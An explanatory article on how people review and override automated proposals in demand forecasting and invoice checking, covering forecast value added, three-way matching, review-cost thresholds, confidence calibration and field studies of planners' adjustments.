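# Human review of automated operational decisions, from demand forecasts to invoice checks

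## How people review automated proposals in planning and invoice checking

In human review of automated operational decisions, employees accept, change or reject what business software proposes. A proposal may be a forecast of next month's demand, an order quantity, a match between an invoice and a purchase order, the ledger account for an expense, or a decision to pay. Changing or rejecting a proposal is called an override. Companies have worked this way for decades with statistical forecasting packages and rule-based accounting systems. More recently, they have begun using language models to read invoices and, in some trials, to make the planner's corrections. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

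### From a demand forecast to an order

Forecasting software fits a simple pattern, perhaps a level with a trend and a seasonal swing, to the sales history of one product, which planners call a stock keeping unit or SKU. It extends that pattern forward, and a planner then adjusts the number. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a review of the field, describes this as the usual way of combining formal methods with judgment. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, in which only a quarter of the forecasts came from a statistical method alone.

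In *Stability and innovation in the use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2020) describe how the UK subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company, which they first visited in 2004, forecast demand. The company used an off-the-shelf package, then seven years old, that extrapolated past demand by exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent months count most. Each month a logistics manager corrected the sales history for periods when the product had been out of stock, ran the package to get a baseline forecast two months ahead, and took it to one of 17 review meetings. There the product manager, the forecaster and colleagues from market research, finance and the commercial side viewed the sales graph on a large screen and agreed the final figure. Their official task was to add market intelligence, such as the outcome of a tender or a competitor's move, but they often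 spent the time looking for a reason for every small change in sales over the last three months.

The package let the forecasters type in a new number, change the model's parameters, shorten the history used to fit the model, or drag the trend line with a mouse. They had often done some of this before the meeting so that the baseline "looked right".

The meetings took about 80 person-hours a month for some 350 SKUs, or just under 14 person-minutes per SKU. With five people in the room, that is less than three minutes of discussion. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin for their 2007 article that people adjust more of the early items on the agenda, then tire and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. If so, some products got less time than others. A retailer in the same article had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week, of which they adjusted about 8%. If they had opened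 every forecast, they would have had about 22 seconds for each in a 40-hour week.

An inventory rule then turns the forecast into an order. A common version adds a safety stock to the forecast and subtracts what the company already has. Suppose the system forecasts 100 units, the planner raises this to 120 because of a promotion, the safety stock is 20 and the warehouse holds 40. The rule orders 100 units instead of 80, because each unit the planner adds to the forecast adds one unit to the order. If demand turns out to be 105, the company ends the month with 35 units in stock instead of 15.

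The arithmetic depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "forecast", but the retailer's staff used the word for numbers that already included a buffer. They would raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 because 550 would cover all but extreme demand. If an inventory rule then adds its own safety stock, the company buys extra stock twice for the same risk.

### Forecast value added

Forecast value added (FVA) is the error of the system's forecast minus the error of the adjusted forecast. In the example, the system missed by 5 and the planner by 15, so FVA is −10, meaning the adjustment made the forecast worse. If demand had been 125, the errors would have been 25 and 5, and FVA would have been +20.

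Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, describes how a company can check whether each step in its forecasting improves accuracy. For each item and period, the company records the statistical forecast, the final forecast after managers' adjustments, and the actual value, so 100 items over 52 weeks give 5,200 records. It then compares each step with the one before, starting with a naive forecast that repeats the last period's figure. In his sample report, the average error is 50% for the naive forecast, 40% for the statistical forecast and 42% for the final forecast, so the managers' adjustments raised the error by two percentage points. He warns that differences of this size can be due to chance.

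The pharmaceutical company could not have made the calculation because nobody had kept the package's original forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin had to reconstruct them with different software. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for forecasting drug sales, therefore preserves every version from the baseline to the published figure. It also notes that comparing reviewers can be misleading, because a planner who gets the difficult products will show larger errors whatever the quality of the overrides.

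Software can now adjust forecasts as well. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a language-model agent at the travel company Trip.com that looks up holidays, comparable weeks in earlier years and notes on past forecasts, and then revises the baseline forecast. The agent can scale or shift the forecast for a range of dates or replace the values for single days, but it cannot alter the sales history or the original baseline. A log records each change with its evidence, which gives a human reviewer a stated reason that a forecast graph shown in a meeting does not. On ticket sales for one Chinese air route over the 2026 Spring Festival, the average error in the holiday window was 102, against 857 for the unrevised baseline and 507 for a conventional model with holiday information. This evidence is limited because it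 covers only one route and one holiday.

### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose a company orders 50 chairs at $100 each. The warehouse records that 48 arrived, and the supplier bills the company for 50 at $103 each.

Software first has to read the invoice. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a production system in which one component identifies the supplier from the top of the page, others split batches and convert the layout into structured text, and a language model extracts the fields. The system gives each field a confidence score, which estimates how likely the reading is to be correct. Fixed checks then test whether the subtotal plus tax equals the total and whether the invoice date precedes the due date. If a field passes, the system raises its score to near certainty. The chair invoice, which bills for 50 chairs when only 48 arrived, would pass these checks because its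 totals still add up.

A three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and allows differences up to a set tolerance. Workday, a maker of business software, calls this the most common matching method. Microsoft's *About Accounts payable invoice matching* gives the example of a 5% tolerance, under which a unit price of 1.05 passes and 1.10 does not. If the company allows the same 5% on price and nothing on quantity, the invoice for the chairs passes on price, which is 3% over, but fails on quantity, because the supplier billed for 50 and the warehouse received 48. The software then raises an exception, which sends the case to a person instead of processing it. With a two-way match, which leaves out the receipt, the company would have paid for the two missing chairs. Even after someone corrects the quantity to 48, the company pays $144 more than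 it agreed, because the price difference is within the tolerance and nobody reviews it.

The software also proposes an account code, which identifies the ledger account for the expense. If the code is wrong, the company still pays the right amount but records the expense in the wrong account. *AccountAgent* (2026) looks up the code in an industry knowledge base and drafts the bookkeeping entry for review in batches. Its developers claim monthly error rates below 0.3%.

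Organisations handle exceptions differently. Harvard University's 2023 instruction sheet, *Hold for Match & Match Exception*, describes a system that holds an invoice if it exceeds the order in quantity, if it exceeds the order in price by $10 or more on non-catalogue items, or if an order of $2,500 or more has no receipt. The system marks the line with a red arrow, and the person who placed the order gets an email. That person can record the receipt, ask the supplier for a credit, or change the purchase order. Six days before the due date, an unresolved hold goes to a more senior approver, who can also approve the exception as it stands and so release the payment. Harvard recommends this override only when the other remedies are unavailable. Changing the purchase order deserves as much care, because the software checks the invoice against it, so the change removes the mismatch even if the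 invoice was wrong.

### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

In both settings, people traditionally approve every proposal. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US federal audit office, describes how staff once compared the order, receiving report and invoice for each payment before an officer authorised it, at the risk of personal liability. By 2000, the volume of transactions had made it virtually impossible for officers to review each payment themselves, and oversight had shifted from single payments to the systems that processed them. But certifying officers at the US Coast Guard's finance centre still approved hundreds of invoices a day one by one, according to GAO's *Coast Guard--Electronic Certification Procedures* (2005).

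When people review only the exceptions, they have fewer cases to check and more information about each. Gosmar and Zenezini's system sends documents below a confidence threshold, typically 80 to 90%, to a screen that shows the original beside the extracted data and highlights the doubtful fields. The reviewer corrects the data, and the system applies the correction to similar invoices still in the queue, so a mistaken correction could spread too. A flagged document takes about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 for an invoice processed entirely by hand. These measurements are not independent, since Gosmar heads AI at the software company Tesisquare. The paper's 97% automation rate counts documents that stayed in the AI pipeline, including those that people reviewed there.

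The weakness is that an unflagged error, whether inside the tolerance or given a high confidence score, never reaches a person. Confidence thresholds therefore depend on calibration, meaning that about 95% of the proposals scored at 95% should be right. The pharmaceutical company also moved toward review by exception. From 2016 a central team generated the baselines and used them to highlight products that needed review. By 2020 the company was introducing a process in which the subsidiaries would adjust only products with positive estimated FVA. This process would select products by whether a person was likely to improve the forecast, rather than by whether the software was unsure.

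Reviewers can also check a small sample of cases thoroughly after the event. Under the federal rules of 2000, agencies could examine a random sample of invoices up to $2,500 instead of all of them. A separate procedure, "fast pay", let them pay trusted suppliers first and verify delivery afterwards, and some agencies combined the two. The examiner then sees the whole file but can no longer stop the payment, only recover the money and fix the procedure. GAO accepted the added risk of undetected overpayments where the cost of the sample plus the expected losses on unexamined invoices was less than the cost of examining every invoice. If checking 10,000 invoices costs $40,000 and checking 500 costs $2,000, sampling saves money as long as the expected losses stay under $38,000.

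Reviewers have the least to do when they check only totals. Each day the Coast Guard sent the Treasury a file of certified payments, and 30 to 45 minutes later the Treasury reported how many payments it had received and their sum. An officer confirmed that the two sets of figures agreed. The officer could not open an invoice or change anything, and made one decision for the whole file. This check can detect a lost or corrupted file but not an incorrect invoice. Matching a single invoice on its total can also miss errors, though Microsoft recommends it for saving staff time. In one example, an invoice for chairs comes to $5,150 against an order of $5,000, a difference of 3%, and nobody notices that two chairs are missing.

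### Why forecasts and invoices differ

Forecasts are always somewhat wrong, so the useful test of an override is whether it brought the forecast closer to actual demand. The planner cannot look up next month's demand in advance, but sales data arrive within weeks for every SKU, whether or not anyone reviewed its forecast. Sales understate demand when a product is out of stock, which is why the pharmaceutical company corrected its history for stockouts.

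An invoice is usually right or wrong, and a reviewer can often find out which on the same day by counting the goods delivered or calling the supplier. A missed error, however, may never surface. Forecasts can later be compared with actual demand, but the ledger has no equivalent check for invoices, and a supplier who is overpaid has less reason to complain than one who is underpaid. A low number of exceptions can therefore mean either that invoices are accurate or that tolerances are loose, and only re-examining paid invoices can show which.

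The difference is relevant to two habits of reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without sufficient checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Forecasting encourages aversion because reviewers see a miss every month, and the textbook chapter *Human judgment* notes that people forgive a human expert's errors more readily than an algorithm's. Invoice checking encourages acceptance because reviewers see a long run of correct matches and are rarely reminded of the wrong ones. However, acceptance rates alone do not show which habit is at work. The retailer's forecasters left 92% of their forecasts unchanged, but with 26,000 a week they had little choice.

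### Segregation of duties

Accounting, unlike planning, requires segregation of duties, which means that one person may not both create and approve a payment. GAO's reasons in the Coast Guard decision are that fraud then requires collusion and that a second person can notice the first one's errors. The internal audit checklist in the University of Toledo's *Finance and Accounting* extends the separation to purchasing, receiving, invoice processing and bank reconciliation.

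The Coast Guard asked GAO whether an officer who certified individual invoices could also confirm the totals of the file that contained them. GAO said yes, because the officer could not change anything at the later step. The same test applies when software drafts the payment. If a single reviewer can change the amount and then release the money, that reviewer has in effect both created and approved the payment. Harvard's senior approvers come close to this when they change the order themselves, unless someone else has to approve the change.

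At the pharmaceutical company, the logistics managers who made the first forecasts also managed the inventory. People have motives to distort forecasts, even though a planner makes no money from padding one. *Human judgment* describes sales staff who inflate forecasts to secure supply or lower them to get easier targets. To address this, the company had everyone at the review meeting agree on the forecast and share responsibility for it.

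## When a human correction improves a decision, in theory

Even a planner with no motive to distort a forecast can make it worse. In the earlier example, the system forecast 100 units and the planner raised this to 120. The change improves the forecast if demand is above 110, the midpoint, and worsens it if demand is below that. Over many forecasts, whether a planner's changes help depends on how they relate to the system's errors.

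### The condition for a helpful forecast adjustment

Let e be the system's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, so that e is negative when the forecast was too low. Let h be the planner's adjustment, which leaves an error of e + h. The variance of the errors measures how widely they scatter around their average. After the adjustments it is

var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2cov(e,h)

The covariance, cov(e,h), is negative when the planner tends to raise forecasts that were too low and cut forecasts that were too high. The adjustments therefore change the variance by var(h) + 2cov(e,h). Since var(h) is positive whenever the adjustments differ from one another, a planner whose changes have nothing to do with the system's errors adds variance. The adjustments reduce it only if

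cov(e,h) < −½ var(h)

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele derive this condition in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* and also state it as a correlation. The correlation between e and h must be below minus half the ratio of h's standard deviation to e's. If the adjustments are typically a fifth as large as the system's errors, the correlation must be below −0.1. If they are as large as the errors, it must be below −0.5. Small adjustments therefore need less skill to help, but the improvement is also smaller.

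Variance leaves out bias, the average error. A system that is always exactly 10 units too high has no variance in its errors, yet it is always wrong. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, counts both, because it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. If the system's average error is μe and the average adjustment is μh, then

change in mean squared error = var(h) + 2cov(e,h) + μh² + 2μe·μh

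The last two terms together are negative when the average adjustment is in the opposite direction to the system's bias and less than twice its size. If the system is 10 units too high on average, the squared bias falls from 100 to 4 when the planner takes off an average of 8 units, but rises to 225 when the planner takes off 25.

Kesavan and colleagues apply the formula to a field experiment in which a retailer's merchants could override an algorithm. The variance of the adjustments was 2,361.16 and their covariance with the algorithm's errors was −2,064.82, well below the required −1,180.58. The overrides therefore reduced the error variance, which changed by 2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48. The average adjustment was only 0.32, so even if the algorithm's average error had been 10 units, the bias terms would have changed the mean squared error by less than 7.

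The same two figures show that the merchants changed the forecasts slightly too much. Multiplying every adjustment by the best constant, about 0.87 (2,064.82 ÷ 2,361.16), would have increased the reduction only from 1,768 to about 1,806. These are totals over all products, and a total can improve even if forecasts for some groups of products got worse.

A gain in accuracy does not prove that the merchants had information the algorithm lacked. Kesavan and colleagues point out that the merchants may have noticed that the forecasts usually run high and marked them down. The software could make the same correction by subtracting its own average past error.

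### Why private information may not be enough

Suppose that promotions and other events unknown to the system raise or lower demand by an amount u. The planner knows about them and adjusts the forecast by k times u, plus a random amount n that has nothing to do with demand. Then h = k·u + n, the system's error contains −u, and the condition becomes

change in variance = (k² − 2k)·var(u) + var(n)

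If the planner judges the size of each event correctly, k is 1 and the variance falls by var(n) − var(u). Even then, the adjustments help only if their random part varies less than the events do. If the planner exaggerates every event by half, k is 1.5 and a quarter of the possible gain is lost. At k = 2 no gain remains, and above that the adjustments increase the variance even though the planner is right about every event and its direction.

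Much of the random part can come from products the planner has no special knowledge of. In an invented example, a planner handles ten products and correctly adds 30 units to one forecast for a promotion, which reduces the expected squared error by 30² = 900. The planner also moves the other nine forecasts by 11 units each, up or down, for reasons unrelated to demand, which adds 9 × 11² = 1,089. Together, the ten forecasts are now worse than the system's, even though the planner was right about the promotion. The meetings at the pharmaceutical company, where people looked for a reason behind every small movement in sales, could easily produce such changes.

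One remedy is to ask planners only how much the forecast should change because of information the algorithm lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares this with asking them for a complete forecast, which requires them to work through the sales history again and introduces random error. The paper proves that asking only for the adjustment produces more accurate forecasts because it avoids this error. The two methods would be equally accurate for a perfectly consistent forecaster. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people handle the sales history more erratically, and shrinks as they handle their private information more erratically.

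Planners may also fail to distinguish between the products they know something about and the rest. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* presents the hypothesis that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose a planner always takes the midpoint. If the system forecasts 100 before a promotion and the planner correctly estimates 140, the final figure of 120 is too low. If the system forecasts 100 in an ordinary month and the planner guesses 110 for no good reason, the final figure of 105 contains 5 units of noise.

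Another error is to count the same evidence twice. A planner who sees sales rising may raise a forecast that already projects further growth. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake as correlation neglect, in which people treat a recommendation as independent of what they know, even though both rest partly on the same facts. In this model, the benefit of the AI's advice is the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for how the person uses it.

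The result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, advice helps even people who combine it badly with what they know. When overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse than they would be without it, because people count the shared information twice, and only a stronger AI makes up for this error. When overlap is high, the best choice is always either the person alone or the AI alone, not the person with advice.

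Amin and colleagues also find that if the AI keeps improving and people never learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best at every degree of overlap. The case for involving a planner is therefore strongest where the planner knows something the system has no access to, such as plans a customer mentioned over the phone. The model's main example is medical diagnosis, though.

### When the error measure decides the answer

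Some true information cannot reduce forecast error, depending on how a company measures that error. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied an industrial company whose salespeople forecast each customer's monthly orders, although most customers ordered once a month or less. In one of their worked cases, a salesperson knows the size of a large order that a customer will place, but not the month.

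Say the order is for 600 units and is equally likely to come in any of the next three months. If the salesperson leaves the forecast alone, the total error over the three months is 600, all of it in the month of the order. If the salesperson adds 200 to each month, the errors are 200, 200 and 400, a total of 800. No other positive adjustment does better than leaving the forecast alone. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen show that the information lowers the expected error only if the salesperson knows the exact month.

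With absolute errors, which most companies use, spreading the large order over the months raises the total error from 600 to 200 + 200 + 400 = 800. With squared errors, it lowers the total from 600² = 360,000 to 200² + 200² + 400² = 240,000. Forecasting the average outcome minimises squared error, whereas forecasting the median minimises absolute error, and in the median month the large order does not arrive. An adjustment can therefore pass the variance condition and still have a negative FVA.

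A similar threshold applies to a customer who may or may not start buying more. If forecasts are judged by absolute error, raising the forecast helps only if the increase is more likely than not. When two such customers are forecast together, a probability of about 30% each is enough, because the chance that at least one buys more is then above one half. If the increase is certain and only its date is unknown, the best forecast has it starting in the middle of the possible period.

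Kerkkänen and Huiskonen add that information can help with planning even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Warehouse staff who know about the 600 units can keep them ready, whichever month the order comes.

### When an invoice is worth reviewing

For an invoice, the company first has to decide whether anyone should look at it. Suppose the software proposes to pay, and the invoice is wrong with probability p. A reviewer catches the error with probability d, and the company then avoids a loss L, so on average this part of the review is worth p·d·L. With probability 1 − p the invoice is correct. The reviewer may still spoil it with probability f, for instance by changing a correct amount, at a cost M. The review itself costs c. It pays when

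p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c > 0

which is the same as

p > (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M)

In an invented example, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, each of which would cost €1,200, and spoils 1% of correct invoices at €50 each. A review costs €4. Review then saves money if the share of wrong invoices exceeds 4.50 ÷ 960.50, which is about 0.47%, or one in 213. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 4.50 ÷ 360.50, or about 1.25%. Reviewing an invoice with a 1% chance of error gains the company an average of €5.11 at the higher catch rate but loses it €0.90 at the lower one. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors reviewers really catch.

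The loss L is the amount the review saves, which can be less than the overpayment. If the company would recover half of its overpayments later anyway, L falls to €600 and the threshold for the careful reviewer doubles to 0.94%. Wrong account codes usually cost even less. At €20 per wrong code, review pays only if more than 27% of the codes are wrong.

The spoiling term is small, at 50 cents per correct invoice, but it makes up a larger share of the threshold when reviews are cheaper. If a review cost 50 cents, spoiled invoices would account for half of the threshold.

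### Confidence scores and limited time

The obvious source for p is the software's confidence score. If the score is calibrated, p is one minus the score, so a threshold of 0.47% means reviewing every invoice that scores below 99.53%. This is far stricter than the 80 to 90% in Gosmar and Zenezini's system. With the other invented costs unchanged, a 90% threshold would suit errors that cost about €56. However, the score in their system covers only the reading of the document, so the invoice for the chairs could get a perfect score and still be wrong. A company therefore has to establish which kind of error a score refers to before using it in the rule.

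If the software's scores are overconfident, the company reviews too few invoices. Suppose the software scores a group of invoices at 99.8%, which implies that 0.2% are wrong, when 1.5% actually are. The company pays them without review and forgoes a gain of €9.91 on each, or about €99,000 on 10,000 invoices. If the scores are underconfident, the company wastes time on unnecessary reviews. For example, if invoices scored at 98% are correct 99.9% of the time, the company loses €3.54 on every review.

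A company can often fix a badly calibrated score by checking a sample of invoices at each score level and replacing the software's figures with the error rates in those samples. This works only if invoices with lower scores have more errors. If the score ranks invoices at random, no threshold will separate the ones more likely to be wrong.

A score can also be accurate on average but wrong for the invoices that most need review. Suppose 90% of the invoices scored at 99.8% come from established suppliers, with an error rate of 0.05%, and 10% come from new suppliers, with an error rate of 1.55%. The average error rate is 0.2%, as the score implies, but every invoice from a new supplier is worth reviewing. The company should check calibration separately for new suppliers, large amounts and other groups in which errors are likely or expensive.

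The buyer of the software may never see the algorithm's detailed score. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider whose algorithm has a calibrated internal score, and a customer who receives advice, can pay for a review, and shares the losses from wrong decisions. Because a review has a starting cost, the provider does best to design the advice around the points at which the customer would start or stop reviewing, and to leave out finer distinctions. A single "please review" flag could then cover both invoices the customer would otherwise have paid and invoices it would otherwise have rejected.

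When reviewers do not have time for every worthwhile case, they should start with those that gain the most per minute, which may not be those most likely to contain errors. Continuing the invented example, suppose one invoice takes six minutes to review at a cost of €4 and has a 1% chance of error, so that reviewing it gains €5.11. Another takes half an hour at a cost of €20 and has a 4% chance of error, for a gain of €17.92. In that half hour, the reviewer could instead check five invoices like the first and gain €25.53.

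Reviewers can also hurry when the queue is long, which lowers d. If a reviewer checks 100 invoices with a 1% chance of error and catches 80% of the errors, the company gains €511. If the company sends the reviewer 200 such invoices and the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, it loses €179. The company should then raise the threshold so that it sends fewer invoices, or pay for more reviewers.

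### Outcomes that nobody sees

To set these numbers, a company has to know who was right when the reviewer and the software disagreed, and often it learns the outcome only of the option it chose. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study a person who supervises a machine without knowing which of them is more accurate. In each case the person has their own opinion and the machine's. They decide whether to act, as a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, and learn the truth only if they act. After each verified case, they update their belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

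Whether the person ever learns if the machine is better than they are depends on how often cases call for action. If the machine is better and such cases are rare, the person never makes up their mind and sometimes still overrules it. If the machine is worse and such cases are common, the person may become convinced that it is better.

The proofs by de Véricourt and Gurkan show why a person stays undecided about whether the machine is better when real problems are rare. Someone who trusts the machine acts only when it raises an alarm, so they see its correct and false alarms but not the cases where it rightly raised none. When real problems are rare, false alarms outweigh correct ones even for a good machine, and the person loses trust in it. They then return to their own judgment and compare the machine's assessments with the results. The machine does well in that comparison, so they trust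 it again and the cycle repeats. Someone who always acts on their own judgment and only compares afterwards does learn which is better.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release on the research, concludes that people can regularly override machines without mistrusting them. Overrides that look like algorithm aversion in a log may come from people who judge fairly by the cases they see.

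Invoices fit the model if "acting" means stopping a payment to investigate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong, and the software flags 80 of them along with 200 correct ones. The reviewers investigate all 280 and find that most of the flags were false alarms. The company pays the other 9,720, of which 20 are wrong, and nobody checks them afterward. The reviewers therefore cannot tell whether the software missed 20 errors or 200. Because they see the false alarms but not the missed errors, they could lose trust in good software or keep trusting bad software.

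### Random checks of accepted cases

A company can find errors it missed by thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted invoices. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose suspicious invoices will find a higher error rate than the rest have. In the ESMT Berlin press release, Gurkan calls for people to learn from machines constantly instead of selectively. Random checks come close to this without anyone examining every case.

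The sample has to be fairly large because errors are rare. In the example, about 0.21% of the accepted invoices are wrong, so 500 checks would find one error on average and often none. If they found none, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, above the review threshold of 0.47%. With 3,000 checks, the company would expect to find about six errors, and finding six would put the rate below about 0.39% with 95% confidence. The company could spread these checks over a year. It could also check one in ten of the large invoices and one in a hundred of the small ones, as long as it counts each error among the large ones ten times and each error among the small ones a hundred times when it estimates the total.

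The checks also have to be better than the ordinary review. If the examiners caught only 30% of errors, they would find about two of the six and conclude that the software makes a third as many errors as it does. It helps if the examiners work from the order, the delivery record and the invoice without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided.

The company can also use the same sample to estimate other inputs to the rule. It can sort the sample by confidence score to see whether the scores are calibrated. If the sample includes invoices that a reviewer has already approved, the company can count the errors the reviewer missed and use that count to estimate d.

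### How overrides change what the system learns

Random checks do not help when an override has altered the data themselves. This can happen in forecasting, because the forecast determines the stock and the stock limits sales. Suppose the system forecasts 120 units, the planner cuts this to 80, and the company adds a safety stock of 20. Customers want 120 units, but the company has only 100 to sell. The records show sales of 100, so the system and the planner both seem to have missed by 20, and FVA is zero. Measured against true demand, the system was exactly right and the planner missed by 40, so FVA is −40. Unless someone corrects the sales history for the stockout, the software will also base its next forecast on 100.

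The effect is more direct with prices, because a seller sees only how many customers bought at the price it charged. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing (2026)* describes a pricing algorithm for holiday lets that learns from the results of the prices it tries. A person either accepts each recommended price or sets their own, and the probability of acceptance depends on the circumstances. If the person accepts the recommendations for ordinary nights and overrides them for festivals, the algorithm never gets results for its own festival prices.

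Overrides can also give the algorithm useful data. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consulting firm's summary of a paper by Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang, reports that a manager and an algorithm together can earn more than either alone. This requires the manager's judgment to differ enough from the algorithm's to improve what it learns, without being so biased that it cancels the algorithm's advantage. An algorithm that always charges about €100 learns little about demand at €120 until a manager tries that price. But if the manager charges €120 only on busy days, the data will show high sales at that price. Without data on why those days were busy, the algorithm may then estimate that price barely affects demand.

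According to CRA, timing matters most. Early overrides are valuable because they improve the data the algorithm learns from, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. A company that judged a manager's early overrides only by that week's revenue could therefore undervalue them.

An invoice processing system that learns from a reviewer's corrections can also learn the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer regularly assigns software subscriptions to the wrong account, the system will soon propose that account itself. The reviewer will accept the proposals, and the override rate will fall even though the books are no more accurate. To notice this, the company needs to have someone else check a sample of the account codes. For prices and orders, it can leave a random share of the system's proposals unchanged to see how they turn out.

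## What company records show about forecast and order overrides

Researchers can test these ideas on company records that contain the system's proposal, the final decision and the outcome. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of this kind, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies with actual demand. The four were the pharmaceutical company and the retailer described earlier, a food company and a maker of household cleaning products. Adjustments improved average accuracy at every company except the retailer.

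Most of the 60,000 forecasts came from the retailer, whose staff left about nine in ten unchanged, so the study covers only roughly 12,900 adjustments. All four companies used older statistical software that ran either exponential smoothing or Focus forecasting, which tries several simple rules and picks the one that would have worked best recently. Nobody had tuned these methods to the companies' own data. At the food manufacturer and the retailer, using the last period's sales as the forecast compared well with the system's forecast. Some of the planners' improvements therefore came from correcting weak forecasts, and the same planners might add less to better software.

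### Raising and lowering forecasts

The detailed figures are in the study's working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). Errors are percentages of actual demand, and the means exclude the most extreme values.

| | Adjustments | Mean error, system → final | Median error, system → final | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
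| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

When the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast, both the mean and the median error fell. When they raised one, the median error fell slightly, but a minority of very bad adjustments pushed the mean up by more than ten points. At the retailer, raising the forecast doubled both the mean and the median error. However, many of these increases were the retailer's usual buffer against running out of stock, not predictions of demand.

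Percentage errors also make raised forecasts look worse than they are. If actual demand is 100, the lowest possible forecast, zero, misses by 100%, while a forecast of 400 misses by 300%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show that many of the usual error measures are unsuited to judging adjustments for single products. But the planners also did worse on raised forecasts in the last column of the table, and this asymmetry cannot explain that result because the column counts only whether demand was above or below the system's forecast.

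In their 2007 article, Fildes and Goodwin put the manufacturers' overall gain at 3.6 percentage points and claimed that it would have exceeded 20 points if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. However, the larger figure is the average gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 is an average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts. Averaged over all of them, a ban on increases would have produced a gain of about 9 points, two and a half times the actual gain.

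Adjustments in the wrong direction may just be mistimed. A planner may expect a promotion to lift sales in May when the effect comes in June. In that case, the June adjustment should usually be right. Fildes and colleagues found that at the manufacturers, after one adjustment in the wrong direction, 33% of those in the next period were also in the wrong direction. Among upward adjustments, the share was 43%.

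Planners' adjustments helped most when they were in the same direction as the latest change in sales. These adjustments reduced the median error by 6.1 points after a rise and 12.1 points after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the event the planner had in mind was already affecting sales and continued into the next period.

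### Small adjustments

According to the variance condition, a small adjustment needs less skill to help than a large one, but the manufacturers' planners often lacked even that much skill. When they raised a forecast by less than the typical amount, demand exceeded the system's forecast only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. When they lowered a forecast, demand was below the system's forecast 63% of the time for small reductions and 79% for large ones. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to the nerve it takes to make a large change, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. In their view, planners therefore make large changes only for good reasons, and small ones when they are hedging or want to show that they have done their job.

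The 2009 article reports that small adjustments often damaged accuracy. The working paper tested whether having the software block them would help, by undoing the smallest half of the adjustments in data held back from the main analysis. The manufacturers' mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for raised forecasts and from 29.8% to 36.0% for lowered ones, although the median error for raised forecasts fell slightly. Many of the small reductions were in the right direction but did not go far enough, so undoing them increased the error. The time small adjustments take is a better argument against them than their effect on accuracy.

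### Correcting the planners' corrections

Fildes and colleagues also tried letting planners adjust forecasts freely and then correcting the result by formula. The simplest formula averages the system's forecast and the planner's, which halves every adjustment. A more flexible one uses past data to estimate how much weight to give the system's forecast and the adjustment, with separate estimates for increases and reductions. If demand has typically risen by 8 units when planners added 20, the formula applies 40% of the next increase.

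On the held-back data, this second formula cut the manufacturers' mean error for raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9%. The system alone had an error of 32.3%, so on this measure the formula undid the harm of the increases but gained nothing from them. It changed little for the manufacturers' lowered forecasts, because the planners already gave their information about the right weight. At the retailer, it was more accurate than both the system and the staff for raised and lowered forecasts alike.

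Such a formula works only if planners keep behaving as they did before. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners may put in less effort if software rewrites their figures, or may inflate their adjustments to get the number they want. A planner who learns that the system applies only 40% of an increase can ask for 50 units to get 20.

### Six datasets instead of one

Four companies are a small sample, and later studies of other companies differed in their questions and methods. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, therefore used a common framework to analyse the publicly available data from six studies, about 147,000 forecasts in all. They asked the same questions of every dataset: when planners adjust forecasts, whether this improves accuracy and reduces bias, whether a large adjustment indicates better information, and whether companies resemble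 each other.

Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of SKUs, which is a weak result for an expensive process. But the planners must have got something right, because sizeable changes unrelated to demand would have made the forecasts for most SKUs worse over time. They may have had private information, or they may just have corrected the system's bias.

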